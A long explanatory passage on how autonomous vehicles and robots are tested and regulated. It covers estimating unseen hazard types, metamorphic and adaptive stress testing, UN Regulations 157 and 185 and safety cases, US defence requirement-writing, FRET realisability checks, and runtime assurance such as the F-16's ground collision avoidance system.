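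Suppose a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual encounters, such as a mattress in the road or a horse at a junction, and sorted them into kinds. If 60 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new kind is 60/1,000, or 6%. This is the share of logged encounters that have no match among the other 999, and so would have been of a new kind if they had come last. If the fleet has an unusual encounter every 1,000 miles, it should expect a new kind about every 17,000 miles.

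The estimate is valuable in an unknown environment because it does not require a list of the missing kinds. It still assumes constant conditions, and it does not indicate whether the new kind will be dangerous. It also depends on how people sort the log. An engineer who has never thought about the angle of a cliff edge will file a shallow edge and a square one under the same heading, and the estimate will be too low.

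Philip Koopman argued in 2018 that whether developers can make a car safe by driving, finding failures and fixing them depends on how many rare kinds of surprise there are. His concern is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare kinds are so numerous that together they account for much of the risk. In both of the following hypothetical worlds, a car meets a surprise every 10,000 miles, and the company drives 10 million miles and then fixes every kind of surprise it has met.

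| | Few kinds | Very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Surprises met in 10 million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds met exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 999 |
| Surprises after the repairs | One per 220 million miles | One per 10,010 miles |

The repairs remove nearly all the risk in the first world and almost none in the second, although the company did the same amount of work in both. The crash rates before the repairs could be identical, but the Good-Turing estimate is close to zero in the first world and close to 100% in the second.

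Koopman concluded that if real roads resemble the second world, a car must be able to recognise an unfamiliar situation and stay safe without a fix made for it. The argument is valid, but it does not establish how heavy the tail is. Waymo's low injury rate suggests that most rare situations either do little harm or can be handled with general abilities such as braking for anything solid, much as one action was enough for Chapman's block-stacking program. But its repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes is what one would expect if each closure differed in some way that mattered. Outsiders cannot calculate the estimate because Waymo's public data count crashes, not kinds of surprise.

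### When nobody can say what was correct

Counting failures requires a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether the system failed. Crashes provide a good one because two people will nearly always agree on whether a crash happened. Many mission goals have no such oracle, and Butler and Finelli warned that judging whether each answer was correct could take longer than producing it.

*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives the example of a robot that parks customers' cars. A regulator might ask what the robot will do about a child left on the back seat, a pet asleep under the car or a person who runs after it shouting. Even when engineers can describe such a situation, they may not know what the robot should do. The same difficulty applies to a cleaning robot. Its owner could define success by the sweeping it does, the kinds of dirt it removes or how the floor looks afterwards,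 and the robot could meet one of these definitions but not another.

Robotaxis have the same problem when the result is not a crash. After a car hit a Waymo that had stopped in a no-stopping zone, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one could ask whether the stop was lawful or whether a taxi would have stopped there. Human taxi drivers often stop illegally, so a stop can break the law and still match what a taxi driver would have done.

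Testing is also harder when a system learns after delivery, because an answer recorded during one test may no longer be the right one to expect in the next. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021) reviewed 45 papers, consulted practitioners through a focus group and interviews, and found no settled standard for testing autonomous systems.

Metamorphic testing lets a tester find faults without knowing the correct answer, by comparing two runs. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, a planner's best route across a field of rocks is hard to verify, but mirroring the field should not change the route's length. Adding a rock may make the best route longer but cannot make it shorter. A planner that breaks either rule has a fault.

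In 2019, Zhou and Sun published a well-known result of this kind for the obstacle detector in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They added random points to the detector's laser measurements, outside the area where the car needed to detect obstacles, which should not have made it miss anything inside that area. They could check this without labelling any obstacles by hand. With ten extra points, the detector lost an obstacle in about 3% of the scenes, and with 1,000 points in about a third.

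A program can also pass by being wrong in both runs, as when a detector misses the same pedestrian with and without the extra points. Some rules that look obvious are false. For example, rain should not change which objects a car detects, but it should change how fast the car drives. The tester also has to think of the change, and an engineer who thought of turning the edge in front of the cliff robot would already have known that the angle mattered.

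### Searching for likely failures

Most miles of ordinary driving, real or simulated, are uneventful, so driving them is an inefficient way to find failures. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program that tries to make the car fail in a simulator by controlling disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors. The program receives a high score if it causes a failure, and a higher one if the disturbances that led to the failure were likely.

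Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian in two cases. In one, the pedestrian makes a single sudden movement with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the other, five unusual sensor errors occur in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The program adds the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives −6.9 for the first case and −11.5 for the second. It therefore ranks the first case higher, and engineers learn about the more likely crash first.

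Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to look for near collisions in a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and others later applied it to cars at pedestrian crossings. Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that the search tended to find crashes that no car could have avoided, and to keep finding the same kind of failure. So they changed the score to reward failures that differed from one another and in which the car had behaved badly. Someone then had to define bad behaviour, which brought back the oracle problem. The search by Bennaceur and colleagues that found a car failing to brake for children is a related method.

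Engineers can't calculate a failure rate just by counting the failures found this way, because the search deliberately makes rare events common. They can correct for this if they know how often those events really happen. For example, if the simulator makes a hazard 1,000 times more common than it is on the road, they count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. Nobody knows those frequencies for an unexplored moon. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, since a different search might have found some.

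The search can vary only what the simulator contains. It might have helped Schiaparelli's engineers by combining winds, speeds and sensor errors in ways they had never tried, but it could not have varied the parachute's area during inflation, because their simulator had no variable for that.

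## United Nations rules for automated driving: from prescribed reactions to a safety case

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a type-approval authority decides whether to allow a new car model on the road by checking it against written rules. It has to decide before there are any crash statistics for the model. Many of the rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments from several continents vote. The forum approved rules for automated lane keeping in 2020 and for automated driving in general in 2026. The 2020 rules largely prescribe how the car must react, whereas the 2026 rules mainly require the maker to argue that its car is safe.

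### A formula for one lane

The forum adopted UN Regulation 157 on 24 June 2020. It took effect on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The regulation covers automated lane keeping, which UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) describes as controlling a car's steering and speed for extended periods. The driver may do something else but must be ready to take over. The original version allowed such systems only in passenger cars, on motorway-type roads and at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to traffic jams.

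Many of its provisions are command-reaction requirements. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must keep at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must begin stopping by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The rules are so detailed that *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner) sets out the first steps for programming them into a traffic simulator as another type of driver.

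Paragraph 5.2.5.2 concerns a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. The automated car must avoid hitting it if the other vehicle holds a steady, lower speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, and TTC, the time to collision, is the gap between them divided by v. Under the regulation, both are measured when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, and the 0.72 seconds must come before that moment. The right-hand side is the cliff robot's stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), divided by v, with a delay t of 0.35 seconds and a firm deceleration a of 6 m/s². The car therefore has to avoid the collision whenever braking that firmly after that delay would be enough.

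Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and a van cuts in 5 metres ahead at 40 km/h. The closing speed is 5.6 m/s, so the time to collision is 0.90 seconds. This is above the formula's threshold of 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres, so the car must avoid the van. If the van had cut in 4 metres ahead, this paragraph would not have required the car to avoid it.

On a wet road where the tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 5.8 metres and hits the van at about 9 km/h. It has broken the rule even though it braked as hard as it could. Another provision requires the car to adapt its speed to the weather, and slowing to 58 km/h beforehand would have prevented the collision, but the regulation lets the manufacturer decide how much the car should slow down.

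The formula covers only vehicles changing lanes, so it doesn't apply if a lorry ahead drops a crate. With the same delay and deceleration, the car needs 29 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but the minimum following distance is only 26.7 metres. If the crate stopped instantly where it fell, the car would hit it at about 19 km/h. The formula also stops applying if the van cuts in and then brakes for a third vehicle, since the van no longer holds a steady speed. And if a lorry is close behind, braking firmly for the van may cause a worse collision than the one it prevents.

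The drafters knew their list was incomplete, so for conditions that the specific paragraphs do not cover, the regulation requires the car to minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. It also offers driver models as a benchmark, but these respond to hazards only by braking, not steering. Even the specific paragraphs needed clarification before they took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an entry on a website that summarises official papers on vehicle rules, lists a proposal to clarify eight points, including the definition of an imminent collision and the time to collision when a vehicle cuts in.

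A formula was workable because the regulation kept the surroundings simple. It allowed the system only on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car stayed in its lane, so it responded to danger mainly by braking, and the gap and closing speed were usually enough to determine whether braking would work. A driver could take over in situations the software could not handle. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the drafters made K narrow enough for a short S to achieve R. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, so the software must also handle vehicles approaching from behind in another lane. A driverless taxi in a city needs far more variables, and nobody has a complete list of them.

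### The vote of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the forum approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The official notification for Regulation 185, dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties do so, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In early December 2026 Regulation 185 was still legally a draft, so no authority could approve a car under it.

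The forum needed two texts because its members belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The global technical regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles, and each country must decide whether to put it into national law. A country that cannot do so need only tell the forum why (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). Lawyers at Sidley Austin think the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text as law (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

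Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both texts cover cars that expect a driver to take over on request and cars with no driver. Regulation 185 also includes buses and lorries. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case and reports from the road.

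### Which requirements name a result

Sidley quotes several performance requirements from the draft global technical regulation. Most of them name results:

| Requirement | Type | What a tester would need to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The system's driving shall not cause a collision | Prohibition that names a result | What caused the collision |
| The system shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving | Mission-level | Which ones were relevant, and whether the response was good enough |
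| If it cannot avoid a collision, the system shall aim to make it less severe | Mission-level | What else the car could have done |
| The system shall immediately show whether a user's attempt to activate a feature has worked | Command-reaction | How soon is "immediately" |

The last requirement is much easier to test than the others because engineers design both the button and the indicator light, so they know nearly everything about the environment that matters. Specified reactions therefore remain useful inside the car, and regulators are still adding detail to this part of the rules. In autumn 2026, for example, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group proposed stronger warnings when a driver fails to respond to a request to take over.

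The authority cannot check the other three requirements with one standard test, so it has to judge several kinds of evidence. It checks that the maker has a safety management system, a set of regularly audited company procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design until the end of the car's life. It also reviews results from simulators, test tracks and public roads, and the maker must show that its simulator is credible. If the evidence is weak, the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in use, the maker must monitor them and investigate and report any safety problems, and each car must carry a data recorder.

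A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. It asked whether regulators should align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires the whole system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a comparison that Regulation 157 used for unlisted situations. This is a harder standard than Waymo's usual comparison with everyone on the road. The competent and careful driver is hypothetical, so the maker has to explain how it defines one. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) names two approaches. A maker can build a reference driver, a model with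 a stated reaction time and braking force, and compare the car with it. Or it can describe how careful drivers behave and check that the car does the same. A later revision of the guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, allows makers to combine approaches and does not presume that any of them is better.

The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. In the earlier example, the van cuts in 5 metres ahead. Suppose one maker's reference driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². This driver would need 6.7 metres to avoid the van, and so would hit it. An automated car that also hit the van would be no worse than the reference, although it would fail Regulation 157's formula. Another maker might expect a careful driver to notice the van's indicator and slow down before the van moved over, and the same car would fail by that standard. The European Transport Safety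 Council, a campaign group, raised a similar problem with a draft of the EU's own rules. It welcomed the requirement for cars to anticipate danger but objected that the draft did not explicitly require assessors to check this ability.

### How a safety case is built

The manufacturer brings its evidence together in a safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that manufacturers must now show how the evidence supports the conclusion that the system is safe, whereas for driver assistance systems they just gathered the documents that standards require. Many draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) describes as a way of linking claims, evidence and context.

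As an invented example, suppose a maker claims that on motorways in daylight its car will not hit a dangerous object merely because the software fails to recognise it. This is a claim about unforeseen situations, since the maker cannot list the objects. The argument has three steps:

1. The laser scanner measures whether something occupies the space ahead, whatever it is.
2. A simple monitor brakes for any solid object in the car's path that is more than 20 cm high.
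3. The car never drives too fast to stop within the distance it has measured to be clear.

For step 1, the maker asks people outside the project to choose 300 objects from a scrapyard, and the scanner detects them all. By the rule of three, the maker can be 95% confident that the scanner misses fewer than 1% of such objects, provided the scrapyard is a fair sample of what falls onto motorways. For step 2, engineers prove that the monitor's code meets its specification. For step 3, they measure braking distances on dry and wet roads.

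The assessor then looks for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim might be false or the argument might not support it.

| Defeater | What it affects | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A pane of glass reflects too little laser light | Step 1 | Add a second type of sensor and test with glass |
| A hole in the road is not an object | The scope of the claim | Add a separate claim about missing road surface |
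| A lorry drops its load into space that was clear a moment ago | Step 3 | Keep further back from lorries and estimate the remaining risk |
| The monitor brakes hard for a cloud of steam and the car behind runs into it | Overall safety, though the claim is still true | Measure how often the monitor brakes for no good reason |

Step 2 is a command-reaction requirement, but its condition is broad enough to cover objects nobody has named. Like van Lamsweerde's satisfaction arguments, the safety case records the assumptions behind this requirement. If a car later hits a pane of glass, engineers can therefore find every step that relied on laser reflections.

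A table cannot include a defeater that nobody has thought of, so the maker can offer only indirect evidence about such defeaters, such as who searched for them, how they searched and how often cars on the road still meet new kinds of hazard. A low Good-Turing estimate from a carefully sorted log would strengthen the maker's case. A maker that had asked only its own designers would have a much weaker case, even if its table looked just as complete.

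### Recognising the edge of the operational design domain

All the evidence in the example is about motorways in daylight. These conditions are part of the car's operational design domain, which the maker must define in detail. According to Sidley, the description has to include where the car may drive, the types of road and speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users it can expect. That description contains much of K. Outside those conditions the car may still drive well, but the safety case gives no reason to expect it. The car therefore has to detect when it is leaving those conditions or about to leave them, because only the car can do so in time.

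Some limits are easy to detect in advance. A map shows the end of a motorway kilometres ahead, and a clock and a light sensor can warn of dusk. Fog is harder to detect early enough. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds that Regulation 157 gives a driver to take over. If the car first detects a fog bank 150 metres ahead, it will reach the fog in about four seconds. The software has to slow the car before then or keep driving safely for a while outside its normal conditions. Ice may be undetectable until the tyres slip, just as Perseverance could not detect that a slope was loose.

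The car can also satisfy every listed condition of the domain and still encounter something its designers never considered. The highway patrol's rolling traffic break, for example, took place on an ordinary Californian freeway. The car detects an exit from the domain by checking a list of conditions, which doesn't replace the ability to recognise unfamiliar situations.

When the car leaves its domain and no driver takes over, it must reach what the new rules call a mitigated, rather than minimal, risk condition. EU rules also prescribe what the car does next. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a fully automated car that has stopped in this way may move again only after its own checks or a human operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. The UN rules are less complete about where the car stops. In a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE notes that makers must report a failure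 to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place. In July 2026 the drafting group postponed work on collisions to which the choice of stopping place might have contributed.

### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious criticism is that the standards are vague. Regulation 185 does not quantify "unreasonable risk", and related rules use similar wording. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) examined an EU draft that required a system to manage "all normal driving situations reasonably expected in the ODD" (operational design domain). Expectations differ by place, since a Californian driver expects traffic breaks and a German one probably doesn't. The phrase also excludes situations that nobody expects, although a general duty not to cause a collision still covers them.

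Supporters reply that precise rules would cover only the situations their drafters had listed. In its comments on the global text, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) similarly preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The cut-in formula supports this view, since it is precise about the van but doesn't cover the crate. But this is a reason not to rely on numbers alone, and regulators can use both methods. China did so in the mandatory standard it published in July 2026. Its representative had told the UN working group that China's rules were based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

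Assessors depend heavily on the maker, which writes the safety case, chooses most of the tests, runs the simulator and defines the careful driver. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published in EUR-Lex, justify this reliance on the grounds that the systems are so complex that tests must be supplemented with the maker's documents. An authority that ran only its own tests would learn far less about the system. The safeguards are audits, the power to demand more tests, and data from cars in use, which can contradict a safety case after approval.

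These safeguards work less well if the maker cannot explain the car's decisions. In October 2026 Japan asked regulators to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the car's actions. In its paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that outsiders can see little of how such a model decides and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Regulators have listed the subject for a second phase of drafting, with proposals due by January 2029.

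A third concern is that countries will judge the same evidence differently. Under the treaty behind Regulation 185, countries that apply a regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a maker could take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority and sell the car elsewhere. When Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the rules on authorities' competence would also cover those receiving another country's approval, Britain's representative replied that they would cover only the authority granting it. ETSC had criticised a related weakness in the EU draft, which might allow an audit alone to confirm that a car follows another country's traffic rules. It wanted tests on that country's roads.

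Siddartha Khastgir, an automated driving researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), expects the regulation to reduce such differences because every country will start from the same requirements. It probably will, compared with having no common rules, but two authorities can still read the same requirement and accept different evidence. Regulators have written a guidance document, due for adoption in March 2027, and set up a workshop where countries can compare interpretations, which first met on 15 October 2026. The workshop can recommend changes but cannot overrule an approval, and authorities can begin granting approvals about two months before the guidance is due.

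## US defence guidance: a robot arm, an undersea vehicle and rules on what must never happen

Authorities that approve cars judge designs that others made for their own customers, but the US Department of Defense also decides what its autonomous vehicles are for. It therefore has to write good requirements before it can test against them. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice to the government teams that run these tests. It reports that engineers can write workable requirements for a system's hardware, power supply and communications, but often cannot do so for its autonomous behaviour.

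### An arm that must avoid objects and pick one up

The guidebook illustrates the difficulty with a team of systems engineers who have no expertise in autonomy and want a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while grasping a tool. Their work often goes wrong in one of two ways.

Some teams specify so much that the autonomy designer has nothing left to decide. One requirement forbids the arm from touching objects, and another requires it to grasp the tool. The tool is an object, so no arm can meet both requirements. The team may instead forbid contact only with listed objects, which removes the contradiction if the tool isn't listed. But the list cannot include everything that might be in the workspace, and the requirement allows the arm to hit anything left off the list.

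Other teams remove the autonomous behaviour from the requirements because they consider it "untestable" or "not specific enough". They keep only a top-level statement, such as "the arm shall assist with repairs", which is too vague for the designer to work out what the arm must be able to do.

Both teams are following the usual advice that requirements should be specific and verifiable. *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) applies this advice in detail to an imaginary driverless vehicle that travels with crewed ones and jams enemy equipment. Middleton judged it too vague to require that the vehicle keep its assigned position in the formation for 95% of manoeuvres. His replacement requires the vehicle to stay 400 to 800 metres from the nearest friendly vehicle sideways and 600 to 1,200 metres lengthwise, and to start and stop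 within 10 seconds of that vehicle. Testers could check this from a log of positions. But if the nearest friendly vehicle breaks down, the requirement makes the driverless one stop too, while the rest of the convoy drives on.

A human driver would follow the convoy without being told to. According to the Department of Defense, military planners have traditionally left many assumptions unstated because they could rely on people to infer them. When software replaces the driver, someone has to write them down for the designers and testers. Few people notice they are making these assumptions, and stakeholders also tend to assume the machine should do the job the way a person would.

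The guidebook's second reason is that nobody knows in advance exactly which situations the system will meet. It also states that complete requirements must list the available actions and the circumstances in which each is correct. Together, these statements imply that nobody can write complete requirements for such a system. Makers of automated cars can reduce the problem by limiting where the car drives, but the guidebook warns that restricting the operating conditions may still not produce adequate requirements.

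Its practical advice is more modest. Engineers should state what the system must achieve and prescribe the method only when it matters. They should ask for the minimum capability needed, set measurable goals where they can and specify which decisions belong to the system. They should also record the conditions they have assumed, check the requirements for conflicts and leave room for changes when unexpected failures appear. People who have tested autonomous behaviour should take part from the start.

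### A better requirement for the arm

Applied to the robot arm, with invented figures, this advice might produce the following draft.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Result | Within 60 seconds of a request, the arm shall put the requested tool in the tray or report that it cannot |
| Measure of success | The arm shall deliver the tool in at least 95% of test workspaces, arranged by people outside the project |
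| Prohibition | Except when gripping the requested tool, the arm shall not press on anything with a force above 20 newtons, directly or through the tool |
| Decisions left to the arm | Its path, its grip and whether to wait |
| Environment assumptions | Tools weigh at most 1 kg, hands move at up to 2 m/s, and the cameras can see every object more than 2 cm wide |

The exception for the requested tool removes the contradiction, and because the prohibition covers "anything", it does not depend on a list that could be incomplete. The force limit, about the weight of a 2 kg bag, allows the arm to set the tool down and brush past a hanging cable. An arm that always reports that it cannot deliver would fail the measure of success. The last row shows what to check again when someone moves the arm to another workshop.

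Force is only a rough measure of harm. A push of 5 newtons is within the draft's limit but could tip a cup of coffee over a laptop. A rule against spilling things would require the arm to recognise an open container. If a technician is holding the requested tool, the draft allows the arm to pull it out of her hand. Engineers can add a line for each of these cases once they think of it, but the team that listed objects was doing the same thing.

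### Requirements that no system can meet

Some faults in a set of requirements are hard to see because no two sentences contradict each other. Suppose a safety officer adds that the arm shall never touch a person's hand. The assumptions allow hands to move at 2 m/s, so if the arm moves at no more than 0.5 m/s, anyone can reach out and touch it. No design could guarantee that the requirement is met, although an arm can easily meet it if people keep their hands away.

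Logicians therefore distinguish consistent requirements from realisable ones. Let x be everything the environment does, y everything the system does, and R(x, y) the statement that all the requirements are met.

- The set is consistent if R(x, y) is true for at least one x and one y.
- The set is realisable if there is a system f such that R(x, f(x)) is true for every x that the environment assumptions K allow. The system has to choose each action from what has happened so far, without knowing what comes next.

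A realisability check tests whether any specification S exists for which S, K ⊢ R, in Jackson and Zave's notation, before anyone has designed one. The safety officer's requirement is consistent with the rest of the draft but makes the draft unrealisable.

One fix is to require only that the arm be at rest when a hand touches it. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 0.2 seconds and 7.5 cm to stop from full speed. A hand can cover 40 cm in that time, so the arm must start reacting whenever a hand comes within 47.5 cm. A suitable arm could do this, but it would stop so often beside a busy technician that it might miss its 95% target.

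Middleton's formation rules contain a similar fault. One rule requires the driverless vehicle to match the speed of the nearest friendly vehicle to within 5 m/s. Another requires it to travel at more than 10 m/s whenever it has to get back into position. If the friendly vehicle is driving at 8 m/s, the driverless one can obey both rules at, say, 12 m/s. If the friendly vehicle is driving at 4 m/s, the first rule allows at most 9 m/s, so the driverless one cannot obey both. Testers who always ran the convoy at 8 m/s would never discover this conflict. Applying the first rule only when the vehicle is in position would remove it.

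### Checking requirements for a robot that dresses people

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) can search for such faults automatically. Users fill in a sentence template much like the one for the turnstile to write requirements such as "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". FRET translates each requirement into temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. It then divides the requirements into related groups and uses a solver to test whether each group is realisable.

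In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) applied FRET to a robot that helps people dress. They started with 146 requirements that three of the researchers had helped derive, in an earlier study, from an analysis of hazards such as a user moving into the robot's path. Translating these into FRET took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with a specialist on the robot. Some sentences contained several requirements and others duplicated one another, so the result was 117 distinct formal requirements.

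Most of these are reactions or rules about order. The timing is "immediately" in 44 and "before" in 38. Only one uses "never", but a prohibition can take other forms, so there may be more. The solver's results varied by category.

| Category | Formal requirements | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk | 42 | Four groups unrealisable from the start; two checks ran out of time and one crashed |
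| Communication and decision support | 35 | Errors in the starting state and two conflicts |
| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | Three errors in the starting state; several checks ran out of time |
| Control and coordination | 10 | Several errors in the starting state |
| Information sharing | 9 | No problems found |
| Performance monitoring | 1 | No problems found |

If the assumptions about the starting state contain errors, the robot could already be violating its requirements when it is switched on. One requirement, for example, is that the dressing must be correct before it is complete. If the assumptions allow the user to be already wearing the garment incorrectly, the robot violates this requirement before it moves. The engineers had assumed an ordinary starting position but had not written it down. Human operators would have made this kind of assumption without being told.

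The two conflicts concern unclear commands. One requirement is that the robot immediately confirm an ambiguous or risky command. Two others require it to use several means of communication before confirming, one when the spoken command is incomplete and the other when background noise is too loud. If a command is both risky and incomplete, the robot must confirm it immediately but also use several means of communication first. Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first requirement so that the robot uses several means of communication before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. They ran the check again but do not report the result, so it is unclear whether the change resolved every conflict.

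The tool can check whether requirements are consistent with each other, but not whether they are correct. The original requirements specified corrective action in a "timely manner", which was changed to 30 seconds on the specialist's advice. The solver would also accept three seconds or three minutes. It ignores probabilities too, so a requirement to detect at least 90% of possible collisions becomes a requirement to detect all of them.

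Translation can also remove part of a requirement. The robot was required to listen for the user's voice while speaking, and to stop speaking if the user spoke. Both requirements became the same formula, which covers only what the robot does after it detects speech, so a robot with a broken microphone would satisfy it.

### Prohibitions for an undersea vehicle

Some engineers propose listing the actions an autonomous system must never take, because nobody can list every correct one. *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Fasano and Silva, 2026), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, applies this approach to uncrewed undersea vehicles. These vehicles may work alone for long periods. Satellite signals do not reach them at depth, and sound carries messages slowly and unreliably, so an operator cannot step in when the software makes a bad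 decision.

The thesis recommends that every programme write negative requirements, or prohibitions, alongside its positive ones. For example, the vehicle shall not enter certain areas, come too close to sensitive infrastructure or continue its mission when its sensors have deteriorated. Each prohibition should be traceable to a particular hazard, law or policy. Retraining the mission-planning software may change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, but the prohibitions stay the same, so engineers can test every new version against them.

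A separate program, which Fasano and Silva call a sidecar, would check the mission software's decisions and block any that broke a prohibition. They suggest that a different contractor might write it, so that the people responsible for mission performance could not relax the limits. Commanders would then need to understand only what the vehicle will not do, and could leave the details of the AI to others.

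The thesis applies its framework to an imaginary surveillance vehicle. It includes no experiment and states that the framework has not been validated on a real programme. Its argument that prohibitions make such vehicles safer and easier to certify is therefore plausible but untested.

Prohibitions should logically be easier to monitor than goals. A vehicle breaks the rule "never enter this area" at a definite moment, and a monitor that tracks its position can detect when it is getting close. The goal "survey the whole area" has no definite moment of failure, because a vehicle that has done nothing for a week might still begin tomorrow. A deadline makes the goal testable, but the monitor may detect the failure only when it is too late to help. The programme still needs positive requirements and a way to test them, because a vehicle that never leaves the pier breaks none of the prohibitions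 in the thesis.

### An aircraft that takes over from its pilot

The sidecar is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a complex controller at a stated limit. The US Air Force has used runtime assurance for years to protect fighter pilots. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot, who is the complex controller in this case.

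Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system shall not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
2. Do not interfere. The pilot must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

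The first two mainly restrict what the monitor itself may do, and they take priority over its purpose. The ranking settles conflicts in advance, such as what to do if only a manoeuvre beyond the aircraft's limits would clear a ridge.

The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity) and hands back control. The pilot can override it.

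A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why the limit has to be a predicted path and not a fixed altitude. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s, and takes one second to roll upright. It loses about 180 metres in that second. After gravity, a 5 g pull leaves at least 4 g to bend the path upwards, so the radius of the curve is at most

v²/(4g) = 250²/(4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 m

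The aircraft therefore loses up to another 1,600 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 metres before it is level. In this dive, the system has to act about 650 metres above the ground. But if it pulled up every aircraft that went below 650 metres, pilots could no longer fly low, which would violate the second requirement. The useful limit is the last point from which the recovery manoeuvre still clears the ground.

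The system's reaction does not depend on why the pilot has failed to pull up. Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet (1,340 metres) before his F-16 recovered by itself. The same reaction would have worked if he had been distracted or had mistaken which way was up.

Flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). DefenceTalk counts 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Lockheed Martin, one of the developers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014 in an undated page, *Auto GCAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the two pages date from different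 times.

This is strong evidence that the system saves lives, but the counts include only successes, so they do not establish a success rate. The laboratory's page also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these deaths. Even if the system had worked all of the first 12 times a pilot needed it, that record alone would show with 95% confidence only that it works more than 78% of the time. In flight tests, it had completed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure by the autumn of 2010, so by the rule of three its failure rate in such conditions was probably below 0.2%. However, those tests could not sample every way a pilot might get into trouble.

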